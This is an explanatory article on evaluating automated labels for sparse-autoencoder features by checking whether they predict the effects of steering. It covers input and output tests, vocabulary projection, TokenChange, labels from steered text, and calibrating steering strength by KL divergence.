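# Scoring feature labels by whether they predict the effects of steering

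## What the test asks, and the background it needs

Automated interpretability uses one language model to write short text labels for the internal parts of another. A label such as "errors in code" is a claim about what a part does, and the claim can be wrong. One way to check it is to turn the part up while the labeled model writes and see whether the text changes as a reader would expect from the label.

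In the best-known case, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a part of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and labelled it accordingly. They then clamped it, meaning that they held its value fixed, at ten times the highest value they had seen it take on ordinary text. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the model's replies to "what is your physical form?" with and without the clamping. Normally, the model answered that it was an AI model and had no physical form. With the part clamped, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". Anthropic let the public talk to this version for one day. When a user asked it how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

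The researchers had written the label only from text that makes the part respond, and they turned the part up in conversations where it would normally have been silent. So the label predicted something that had played no role in writing it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes these early experiments as qualitative. The team turned parts up and down and looked at whether the output changed in intuitive ways. That is good enough for a part with a clear label, such as the bridge, but it doesn't scale to millions of parts, many with vaguer labels. It also gives no number for comparing two labels for the same part. An output test makes the same check and gives each label a score.

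### The model, the autoencoder and the label

The subject model, the one whose parts need labels, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To generate text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Changing the vector at a middle layer can therefore shift the probabilities, and because each drawn token becomes part of the next input, a modest shift can change the whole passage.

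The individual units inside the layers, the neurons, make poor objects for labelling. Most of them respond in several unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the model's vector in more legible units. It has two halves. The encoder takes the vector $x$ and computes a value for each unit $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

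Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and penalises large values of $f_i$, so most units stay at zero on any given token. A feature is one such unit, with an activation value $f_i(x)$ that depends on the text and a fixed direction $d_i$ in the model's activation space. The bridge feature belongs to an SAE with about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 were active, and with these the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained recovered at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's vectors, leaving up to 35 percent as error.

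Steering means changing a feature's value while the model runs. To clamp feature $i$ at a value $c$, Templeton and colleagues split the vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed the one value inside the reconstruction, and added the error back untouched. The arithmetic reduces to

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

so clamping pushes the vector along the feature's direction and alters nothing else at that layer. They did this at every token position and let the later layers run as usual. Interesting effects typically required values outside the range that the feature reaches on real text, perhaps, they suspected, because a feature normally fires together with related ones and they were moving it alone. At something like a hundred times the maximum the model broke down and might repeat a single token forever.

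A feature's label usually comes from the inputs that activate it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the now common method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the subject model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second language model, the explainer, 40 passages of 32 tokens with the activating tokens marked, and the explainer wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. If the explainer reads only the passages with the highest activations, the label tends to be specific but miss weaker cases. If it reads passages from every level of activation, the label can become too broad to mean much. Newer systems give the explainer more to do. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models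 with Agents*, describe an agent that proposes competing labels and tests them with prompts it writes before settling on one.

### Encoded information and used information

The usual check on a label is an input test, in which another language model, the judge, reads the label and a mix of passages and picks out those that activate the feature. In one version, detection, the judge assesses each passage as a whole. In another, fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group that developed both versions, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers passages that don't activate the feature, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't".

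A label can pass such a test and still be a poor guide to what the feature does. An input test measures how text correlates with activation values, not how later layers use those values, and a model may carry information that its later layers never use. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that the information a network encodes differs from the information it uses. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, one of their own features could respond reliably to something "and then have no function".

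They also offer some evidence that this matters in practice. On a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, they switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed that preference most. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between activation and effect was 0.12. Two prompts are limited evidence, and a feature with little effect on one prompt may have a large effect on another, but these figures make it hard to defend activation as a stand-in for effect.

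Steering a feature can also have an effect that differs from what its trigger suggests. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but pushes the output towards war. Together, the trigger and the effect suggest something like "trade war" or "bidding war". A label written from the activating text alone would lead a reader to expect steering to produce more business talk. Some features, called output features, have effects that are easy to describe although their triggers are not.

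### The first audit with both questions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sets up the two questions as separate tests of the same labels. It takes its labels from the largest automatically generated set at the time, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI produced by having GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The labels describe neurons rather than SAE features, which affects how far the results apply to SAE features.

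The first test, the observational mode, treats a label as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001" and so on, and the label is right if the neuron activates on all of these strings and on no others. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6 percent whose labels had the best scores in the original work. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing strings the label covers. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. Precision, the share of covered strings that activated the neuron, was 0.64. Recall, the share of activating strings that the label covered, was 0.50. Random pairings of labels and neurons scored zero on a measure combining the two, so the labels did carry information, but the scores were low for labels that had been rated among the best.

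Labels with such high scores could do so badly because the original score came from only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If a fraction $p$ of passages contain it, the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$ when $p$ is small. For a string that appears in one passage out of a thousand, the chance is about half a percent, so the bad label nearly always gets a perfect score.

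The intervention mode goes after use. It needs a task that turns on the labelled concept and that the model gets right every time, for instance completing "The year after Y is". Huang and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's value.
2. Run it on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but with the neuron's value replaced by the recorded one.
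3. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron may well respond to years, but the model isn't getting the year from there.

The measure is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer. Since a concept may be spread over many neurons, the team swapped groups of neurons at once. They picked common concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions, locations) that together covered 27 percent of all labels, and built tasks such as converting units, changing verb tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4 gave them the relevant label, then swapped the top 1 percent, the top 6 percent, and so on up to all of them. They did the same for neurons chosen at random and for neurons whose activations on the test inputs tracked the concept most closely.

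Neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels did about as well as randomly chosen ones, except on numbers, where they did better but still fell far short of the third group. The experiments gave no evidence that the neurons causally represented the concepts in their labels, and swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in any task.

Swapping the third group of neurons did change the answers, often strongly, so neurons that carried the concepts existed and the labels did not identify them. The failures with single neurons are weaker evidence against the labels. If hundreds of neurons together represent a year, even a perfectly accurate label on one of them would fail the swap test. SAEs are partly meant to avoid this problem by gathering what is spread across many neurons into one direction. This is a reason to expect SAE features to do better, but it doesn't prove that they do.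 Huang and colleagues warn against extending their findings directly to other architectures.

### The steps of an output test

The demand for a causal check did carry over, but adoption has been slow. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), still found most automated measures correlational. Part of the reason must be the effort involved. The swap needs a task designed around the concept, and nobody is going to design one for each of 34 million features. An output test needs no such task. The steered model writes freely, and a judge compares the writing with the label. The test has five steps.

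1. Write the label. An explainer does this from activating text, as above, or from what the feature does to the output.
2. Steer the feature at a set strength. The usual yardstick is KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the unsteered model. Without a fixed strength the scores are not comparable, because a hard enough push forces the same output on every prompt, and output like that is trivially easy to describe.
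3. Generate text, starting from open-ended prompts such as "I think", which leave room for the feature to show itself. If the prompt mentions San Francisco, a bridge in the reply proves little.
4. Ask the judge how well the label matches the text. In the intervention score of Paulo and colleagues, the question is how much more likely the judge finds the label after reading steered text; in the three-way choice test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the judge has to pick the text that belongs to the label out of three sets.
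5. Compare with controls, either text that the model wrote without steering or text that it wrote while some other, randomly chosen feature was turned up. A broad label like "descriptions of places" will fit a good deal of ordinary writing. If it fits the control text as well as the steered text, the test has given no reason to credit the feature with the effect.

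## Writing a label from what a feature does to the output

The usual method writes a feature's label using only text that activates the feature. If the label is supposed to predict the effects of steering, it makes sense to show the explainer some evidence of those effects. Producing that evidence can take as little as one matrix multiplication per feature or as much as generating dozens of passages.

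Paulo and colleagues suggest that some features may be easier to label from their effects than from their triggers, because the explainer only has to find a pattern in the output. To describe a trigger, it has to approximate the computation that led to the feature, which may be hard if the subject model is capable and the task is difficult.

### Projecting the direction onto the vocabulary

The cheapest evidence needs no text. Since steering adds a feature's direction to a vector that the model finally multiplies by its output matrix, one can multiply the direction by that matrix straight away and see which tokens it favours. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this vocabulary projection, or VocabProj; it is also known as the logit lens. For a feature with direction $v$,

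$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final vector just before the output matrix. Each entry of $w$ is a score for one token. A high score means that the direction promotes the token, and a strongly negative one means that it suppresses the token.

Here is a toy case with three dimensions, four tokens and no LayerNorm. The feature's direction is $v = (2, 0, -1)$.

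| Token | Row of the output matrix | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| war | (1, 0, 0) | 2·1 + 0·0 − 1·0 | 2 |
| conflict | (0.8, 0.3, −0.2) | 2·0.8 + 0·0.3 − 1·(−0.2) | 1.8 |
| table | (0, 1, 0) | 2·0 + 0·1 − 1·0 | 0 |
| peace | (−0.5, 0, 1) | 2·(−0.5) + 0·0 − 1·1 | −2 |

If there were no later layers, adding $v$ once to the model's vector would raise the score of "war" by 2 and leave the score of "table" unchanged. Because the model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, the odds of "war" against "table" would rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. In a real model, LayerNorm acts on the whole vector and not on one feature's share of it, so the entries of $w$ are good for ranking tokens but don't give the change in their scores.

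Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the explainer. In the prompt, they warn that the list may contain noise, such as symbols or programming jargon, and ask for one specific sentence on the theme that the relevant tokens share.

Either of a feature's two SAE vectors, the encoder weights or the decoder direction, can be multiplied by either of the model's two vocabulary matrices. These are the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four pairings on small samples and measured the share of labels that passed an input test. In this test, a model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on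 average. The table gives the results, with 95 percent confidence intervals, for the subject models Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small.

| Pairing | Llama-3.1 8B (64 features) | GPT-2 small (24 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, unembedding | 0.27 (0.17–0.39) | 0.29 (0.12–0.50) |
| Encoder, unembedding | 0.14 (0.06–0.25) | 0.25 (0.12–0.46) |
| Decoder, embedding | 0.20 (0.11–0.31) | 0.25 (0.08–0.46) |
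| Encoder, embedding | 0.16 (0.08–0.27) | 0.21 (0.08–0.42) |

They chose the decoder and then compared the two matrices on a larger sample. Unembedding scored higher again, with 0.41 (0.35–0.47) against 0.37 (0.31–0.43) on Gemma-2 2B, 0.14 (0.11–0.19) against 0.12 (0.08–0.16) on Llama, and 0.20 (0.13–0.28) against 0.13 (0.08–0.21) on GPT-2 small.

The same pairing scores highest in every column, but all the intervals overlap. One pairing scored 0.27 on a Llama model with 64 features and 0.14 on the same model with 320, which suggests how noisy the small samples are. Gemma 2 and GPT-2 also use the same weights for the embedding and unembedding matrices, so the gap on those models probably comes more from normalisation details and chance than from the choice of matrix. The comparison also used an input test, which is an odd way to choose a method for describing outputs. The better argument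 for using the decoder and the unembedding matrix is that steering adds the decoder direction, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into token scores.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that projection's labels do worse on the output test for features in early layers and gradually improve with depth. They don't explain the trend, but a possible cause is that the formula skips every layer between the feature and the output. It skips few layers for a feature near the end of the model, but a feature in the third layer of Gemma-2 2B has 23 layers above it, which can read its direction and write something quite different into the vector. The model never multiplies the output matrix by the early vector alone, so the tokens that product gives may have little to do with the feature's actual effect.

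### Clamping the feature and watching the tokens

The remedy is to run the layers that projection skips. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their version TokenChange. It goes as follows:

1. Take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. Run the subject model on them and record the score of every vocabulary token at every position.
3. Clamp the feature at a high value and run the same prompts again.
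4. For each vocabulary token, average the change in its score over all 1,024 positions.
5. Give the explainer the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking.

In symbols, the change for token $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{p=1}^{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32}\left[z'_t(p,j) - z_t(p,j)\right]$$

where $z_t(p,j)$ is the token's score at position $j$ of prompt $p$ and $z'_t(p,j)$ is its score with the feature clamped.

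For a feature in the last layer, $\Delta$ and the projection $w$ should rank tokens in nearly the same order, because only the final rescaling lies between the feature and the output matrix. In earlier layers the rankings can differ, and $\Delta$ is then more trustworthy because it comes from an intervention on the running model. In practice the two methods often produce similar labels. For one feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B, the projection label was about days, weeks, weekends and months, and the TokenChange label was about weeks and weekends, "along with some programming or markup elements", which look like noise from the token list.

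A feature is normally inactive on most random prompts, so clamping forces it into contexts where the model never uses it. Averaging across prompts also favours tokens that the feature promotes everywhere. If a feature promotes "war" after "trade" and "bidding" but something else after other words, the average will obscure that pattern.

The explainer prompt of Paulo and colleagues contains ten prompts that activate the feature, each with the next tokens that the intervention increased most. The explainer can therefore use the context to infer which continuation the feature promotes in which setting, and can ignore a prompt that gives an odd result. Finding the activating prompts requires running a corpus through the model, just as for a label written from inputs. Projection and TokenChange don't need activating prompts, so they can label even features that never activate on the corpus.

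### What the token methods cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOPs) it would take to label every MLP neuron in Gemma-2 2B. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of each layer that contains the neurons.

| Evidence for the label | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Activating text (25,000 sequences of 128 tokens) | $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ |
| VocabProj | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ |
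| TokenChange | $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ |

On these figures, collecting activating text takes hundreds of times more compute than either output method, and TokenChange takes the least. The gap grows to seven or eight orders of magnitude if the corpus is as large as The Pile.

The figure for TokenChange needs a closer look, because it seems to cover one feature and not all of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues count about 6 FLOPs per model parameter for each token. Gemma-2 2B has roughly 2 billion parameters outside its embeddings, so a token costs about $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs. At that price:

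- Activating text takes 3.2 million tokens, or $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. This matches the table. One pass over the corpus records the activations of all neurons at once, so the cost doesn't depend on how many neurons need labels.
- Projection takes one vector-matrix product per neuron, about $1.2 \times 10^9$ FLOPs. Gemma-2 2B has about 240,000 MLP neurons, which gives $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ and again matches.
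- The $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ for TokenChange pays for about 8,200 tokens. That is one normal and one clamped pass over 32 sequences of 128 tokens, enough for a single neuron.

A clamped pass gives information only about the neuron that was clamped, so each neuron needs a separate pass. With prompts of 32 tokens, each clamped pass takes about $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs, and 240,000 of them take roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$, about 75 times the compute used for the activating text. Reusing the computation below the clamped layer would save perhaps half.

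The sensible choice depends on how many features need labels. Projection takes almost no compute at any scale. TokenChange takes less compute than processing the small corpus of 25,000 sequences for up to about 3,000 features, and less than processing the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues use for up to about 10,000. Beyond that, it takes less only when the alternative is a very large corpus. These comparisons exclude the explainer, which every method must run once per feature. Paulo and colleagues report an explainer cost of $200 per million features for labels from activating text, and running the explainer on lists of 40 or 100 tokens should cost less than running it on 40 passages.

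### What a list of tokens leaves out

Gur-Arieh and colleagues list several limits of their two methods. The first is that the methods describe a feature with a list of vocabulary tokens, and some effects can't be expressed that way. A positional feature, which depends on where a token stands in the text and not on which word it is, may have a regular effect that no set of words describes.

They also did not separate promotion from suppression. The explainer gets tokens from both ends of the ranking, and the VocabProj prompt presents them as one list of tokens "related to a specific vector". In the toy case, the explainer would get "war", "conflict" and "peace" together and could reasonably write "war and peace". Someone who turned that feature up to get more text about peace would get more about war instead. Marking which tokens the feature promotes and which it suppresses would be easy,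 and a label meant for steering in one direction should probably use only the tokens from that end.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the output-based methods are sensitive to the wording of the explainer prompt, although the other prompts they tried for VocabProj, including some with worked examples for each subject model, brought no significant improvement. An explainer can easily read too much meaning into a list of tokens. For another layer-19 feature, the TokenChange label centred on the term "general", while the projection label described "self-reflection, purpose, and generalization" and themes in literature or philosophy. It is hard to know which label is closer without seeing the tokens, but the second reads like an attempt to summarise a list with no theme. A simple safeguard is to let the explainer answer that it sees no pattern, which the VocabProj prompt doesn't do.

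Even a good token list shows only how a feature affects the next token. If a feature makes the writing more formal, or makes a character break off and talk about the story, the effect emerges over a whole passage and may not make any particular word more likely.

### Labels from longer steered text

The alternative is to generate text with the steered model and label the feature from that text. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used this method to study how a chat model represents the speaker it is voicing, whether that is its default assistant character, a persona that the user assigns, or a character in a story. The subject model was Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, and the features came from layers 9, 17 and 22 of its 34. The study left out layer 29 because steering there, with only five layers remaining, had little effect on the text. Projection, by contrast, works best where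 few layers remain.

They steered by adding a multiple of the feature's direction at every token,

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, m_f\, d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the direction, $m_f$ is the highest activation they had recorded for the feature, and $\alpha$ is either 2 or −2. They used twelve fixed prompts: four about the assistant's identity, four that assigned a persona and four that asked for a story. For each prompt and each sign of $\alpha$, the model wrote three texts, one by always choosing the most probable token and two by sampling. This makes $12 \times 2 \times 3 = 72$ steered texts per feature, to which they added 36 unsteered ones for comparison.

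A judge model, Qwen-3.7 Max, read all 108 texts. For each of six groups, one per combination of prompt type and steering direction, it described the most coherent change under steering and listed the texts that showed it. Danilov and colleagues kept a feature only if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 texts showed the effect. They then read the judge's output for each remaining feature and assigned the label by hand.

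Several of the resulting labels describe behavior that would be hard to spot in a list of 50 tokens, such as commenting on the task instead of doing it. One feature in layer 9 makes the model discuss what it would be like to play the persona instead of playing it. Another makes it explain how a story should be written. A feature in layer 17 makes the assistant and the assigned personas, but not characters in stories, validate and comfort the user. Danilov and colleagues did not run a projection on these features, so there is no direct comparison with token lists.

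Danilov and colleagues steered features both up and down. Of the 92 features that made the prose more vivid and literary when turned up, 11 made it plain when turned down and also brought out the assistant, which commented on the story or gave the characters its own manner of speech. A label based only on upward steering would have said "literary prose" and missed half of the behaviour. They also argue against the simpler test of switching a feature off. SAEs often split one concept over several features, so the remaining features can still produce the behaviour, and the test wrongly suggests that the missing one does nothing. In a preliminary check, switching off a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they already knew it was tied to.

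The judge read the texts accurately. On 191 texts for 25 features, a human annotator confirmed 90 percent of the effects it reported, and it found 98 percent of the effects the annotator saw. A second annotator agreed with the first on 93 percent of texts. But accurate reading is not enough to make the labels trustworthy, because a strong push in almost any direction changes the text, and a judge asked for the most coherent change will usually find one. Danilov and colleagues tested this with 50 random directions per layer at the same scale of strength. The share that passed the same consistency filter as the features was 72 percent in layer 9, 60 percent in layer 17 and 40 percent in layer 22.

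The real features differed from the random directions in the content of their effects. Between 69 and 85 percent of the random directions that passed had effects too weak or too different across prompt groups to fit any category, compared with 21 to 26 percent of the features. No random direction brought out the assistant. So a consistent effect in 10 texts out of 12 is weak evidence that a feature means anything, and anyone who labels features from steered text should put some random directions through the same process before believing the results. The labels also need testing on new prompts, because a test on the original prompts would only show that a label describes the text it came from.

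The method also takes a lot of work. Besides the 108 texts that the judge has to read, a person has to settle each label. That is feasible for the 529 features that Danilov and colleagues ended up with across the three layers, but not for an SAE with 65,000 features per layer.

### Showing the explainer both directions in pictures

The same idea works for models that process images, where the evidence can be a picture. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, start from a problem that also affects text labels. Two features may respond to the same region of the same photographs even though one encodes whether a pattern is present and the other encodes how dense it is. Looking at more photographs that activate them won't distinguish the two.

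A vision model divides an image into small patches and represents each as a vector. Gu and colleagues scaled one feature's activation down or up in the patches where it was strongest, and used a separate decoder network to turn the altered vectors back into an image. The explainer could compare an image with less of the feature to one with more of it. Judging from the natural images, one feature in a set of bird photographs could have represented pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail, or a bird in flight. When the feature was amplified, the tail turned bright white, which suggested that the feature represented the colour.

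To measure the benefit, they showed GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, two new images along with different kinds of evidence about a feature, and asked which image would activate the feature more. Guessing would score 50 percent. They ran this on 1,000 features with five image pairs each, for four datasets and two vision models. When the judge already had strongly and weakly activating images, adding the reconstructions raised accuracy in seven of the eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth. Adding the weakly activating images, which are much easier to get, had helped far more. On bird photographs with one of the vision models, they raised accuracy from 66.3 to 73.0 percent.

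These figures are for a judge that looks at the pictures directly. Gu and colleagues also had a model write a one-sentence label from the evidence and gave the judge only the label. The comparison covers 200 features and 1,000 image pairs.

| Evidence | Accuracy from a text label (%) | Accuracy from the images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating images | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| The same, with reconstructions | 64.7 | 65.4 |
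| Strongly and weakly activating images | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| The same, with reconstructions | 67.1 | 72.9 |

For text labels, the reconstructions helped a little when the explainer had only strongly activating images, but the gain of 1.8 points is not much larger than the sampling error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 pairs. When the explainer had both kinds of natural image, the reconstructions did not improve the label, although they clearly helped a judge who could see them. Gu and colleagues attribute this to how little information fits in a single sentence. If so, better evidence about a feature's effects will not improve a label that is too short to include it.

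There are two reasons to be careful in applying this to language models. First, the benchmark tests labels on inputs, so it doesn't show whether they predict the effects of steering. Second, the reconstructions are imperfect. When Gu and colleagues fed the edited images back into the vision model, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time. In the other cases, the explainer saw an image that was meant to show more of the feature but didn't activate it more strongly. Steered text can be checked the same way, by running it through the subject model without steering and seeing whether the feature is active.

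### Combining input and output evidence

Labels based on what triggers a feature often differ from labels based on its effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two by hand for 100 features of Gemma-2 2B. In 41 percent of cases, the label from activating text and the label from projection were similar. In 23 percent, the projection label was broader than the label from activating text. In another 23 percent, the two described different aspects that made sense together, as with the feature that responds to business news and promotes war. In the remaining 13 percent, the labels had no clear relation. The sample included only labels that had passed both an input and an output test, so unrelated pairs are probably more common among features in general.

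Ensemble Raw, the first of two main methods tried for combining the evidence, gives the explainer all of it at once. The input section of the prompt lists the five sentences that activate the feature most strongly, with an activation value for each token. The output section lists the tokens from projection or TokenChange. The explainer is asked for one or two sentences on what triggers the feature and what the feature does once triggered, and may connect the two if they are related. In a worked example in the prompt, a neuron detects present-tense verbs ending in "ing" and then outputs words about movement towards something.

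In the second, Ensemble Concat, each method produces a label from its own evidence, and the final label is these labels joined end to end. No model reconciles them, so a mistake in one cannot distort the other, but the reader has to work out how they fit together.

Raw evidence generally scored better on the input test, and joined labels scored best on the output test. The team also asked a model to merge the finished labels into one description, which did worse on both tests. A summary of two short labels has to leave something out, and that may be the word the judge needed. It is safer for a catalogue of features to store the trigger label and the effect label in separate fields and join them when needed, because a failed output test then counts against the effect label alone.

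## Steering every feature at a comparable strength

A label may fail an output test because it is wrong, but even a good label can fail if the steering is too weak to change the text or so strong that the text becomes incoherent. To compare labels fairly, a tester has to steer every feature at a similar strength.

### Adding, clamping and removing

A tester can add a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the model's vector, clamp the feature at a chosen value, or remove the feature by clamping it at zero. The table shows the effect of each method at a token where the feature is inactive and at one where it has the value 8.

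| Intervention | Change to the vector | Feature inactive | Feature at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 5 | $5\,d_i$ | $+5\,d_i$ | $+5\,d_i$ |
| Clamping at 5 | $(5 - f_i(x))\,d_i$ | $+5\,d_i$ | $-3\,d_i$ |
| Clamping at zero | $-f_i(x)\,d_i$ | no change | $-8\,d_i$ |

Clamping a feature at 5 raises it where its activation was below 5 and lowers it where it was above. To avoid these changes of sign, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steers by adding instead. Testers who clamp can avoid them by choosing a value above any the feature reaches on its own, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Clamping at a negative value removes the feature and also pushes the vector opposite to the feature's direction, something the feature itself could never do.

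Clamping a feature at zero has no effect where the feature is inactive, so it requires prompts that activate the feature. Its strength also can't be adjusted, so it is unsuitable for comparing features at equal strength. Paulo and colleagues ran it as a separate experiment and used additive steering for their other experiments.

Clamping runs the model's vector through the SAE, which leaves an error $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. If the model continued from the altered reconstruction alone, its vector would be

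$$x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i - \varepsilon$$

The last term is unrelated to the feature and would be there even if $c$ were the feature's current value. If it were left in, it would damage every steered text but none of the unsteered ones, and any measure of steering strength would include that damage. Paulo and colleagues therefore add the error back after clamping, as Templeton and colleagues did. Additive steering doesn't need this correction because it never replaces the vector with a reconstruction.

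### Where the push starts

Paulo and colleagues steer at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model writes after it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues clamp the feature at all positions, including those in the prompt. The difference matters because later layers let each token draw on the vectors of earlier ones. Suppose the prompt is a 60-token passage about business and the feature promotes war. Steering at every position changes how the model represents the whole passage, and the continuation may mention war for that reason. Steering only from the last token onward leaves the representation of the earlier text unchanged. With a prompt as short as "I think", the two methods probably give much the same result.

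### Why equal coefficients give unequal pushes

In demonstrations, researchers have tended to choose the strength case by case. Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, but a feature about transit infrastructure at five times. With the transit feature clamped, the model answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk" when asked for the best way to a nearby grocery store. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recount this example in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, where they tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 with publicly available SAEs. They got basic steering to work but found it fragile, since the results depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

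The same coefficient can steer some features much harder than others, because in some SAEs the decoder directions differ in length. Duan steered 300 features of a Llama-3.1 8B SAE with the same coefficient and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the length of a feature's direction and the size of its effect.

The effect of a coefficient also depends on the layer. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, applied one grid of coefficients to several layers of Gemma-2 2B. The grid worked at layer 22, but at layer 24 much of the output became incoherent. They attribute this to the length of the model's vectors, which is about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same grid steered about 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24. This explanation holds only if they multiplied the coefficients by this length, a step missing from their steering formula.

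If steering is too weak, a correct label fits the text no better than a wrong one, and if it is too strong, the output is trivially easy to label. One feature could therefore score better than another only because its coefficient had a larger effect. This is why Paulo and colleagues set the steering strength by its effect on the model's predictions rather than by the coefficient.

### Measuring strength by KL divergence

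For an intervention $I$ and a distribution of prompts $\pi$, they define

$$\sigma(I;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_I(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_I) = \sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{p_I(t)}$$

where $p$ gives the clean model's probabilities for the next token $t$ and $p_I$ gives the steered model's. Here is the calculation for one prompt and a vocabulary of three tokens.

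| Token | Clean | Steered | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) | 0.458 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.3) | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) | −0.183 |

The sum is about 0.275 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. To get $\sigma$, one averages such sums over the prompts.

The KL divergence can depend on the order of the two distributions, although in the table both orders give the same value because tokens A and C just swap probabilities. If steering had produced (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), the divergence would be 0.67 with the clean distribution first and 0.39 with the steered one first. Anyone reusing a published KL target should check which order it refers to.

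In another simplified case, steering raises a token that the clean model almost never picks to probability $q$ and shrinks the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion. The divergence is then $-\ln(1-q)$, so the promoted token has a probability of 22 percent at a KL of 0.25, 39 percent at 0.5, and 63 percent at 1. If steering had the same effect at every step, the promoted token would make up nearly two thirds of the text at a KL of 1.

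To give each feature the same $\sigma$, Paulo and colleagues use a binary search:

1. Pick a target, say 0.5, and a range of coefficients.
2. Steer with the coefficient in the middle of the range, run the scoring prompts and average the KL.
3. If the result is too low, continue with the upper half of the range. If it is too high, continue with the lower half.
4. Stop when the KL is within 10 percent of the target, here between 0.45 and 0.55.

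The search takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. It relies on KL always increasing with the coefficient. Occasionally it doesn't increase, and the search ends outside the tolerance, so Paulo and colleagues report the average KL they observed as well as the target.

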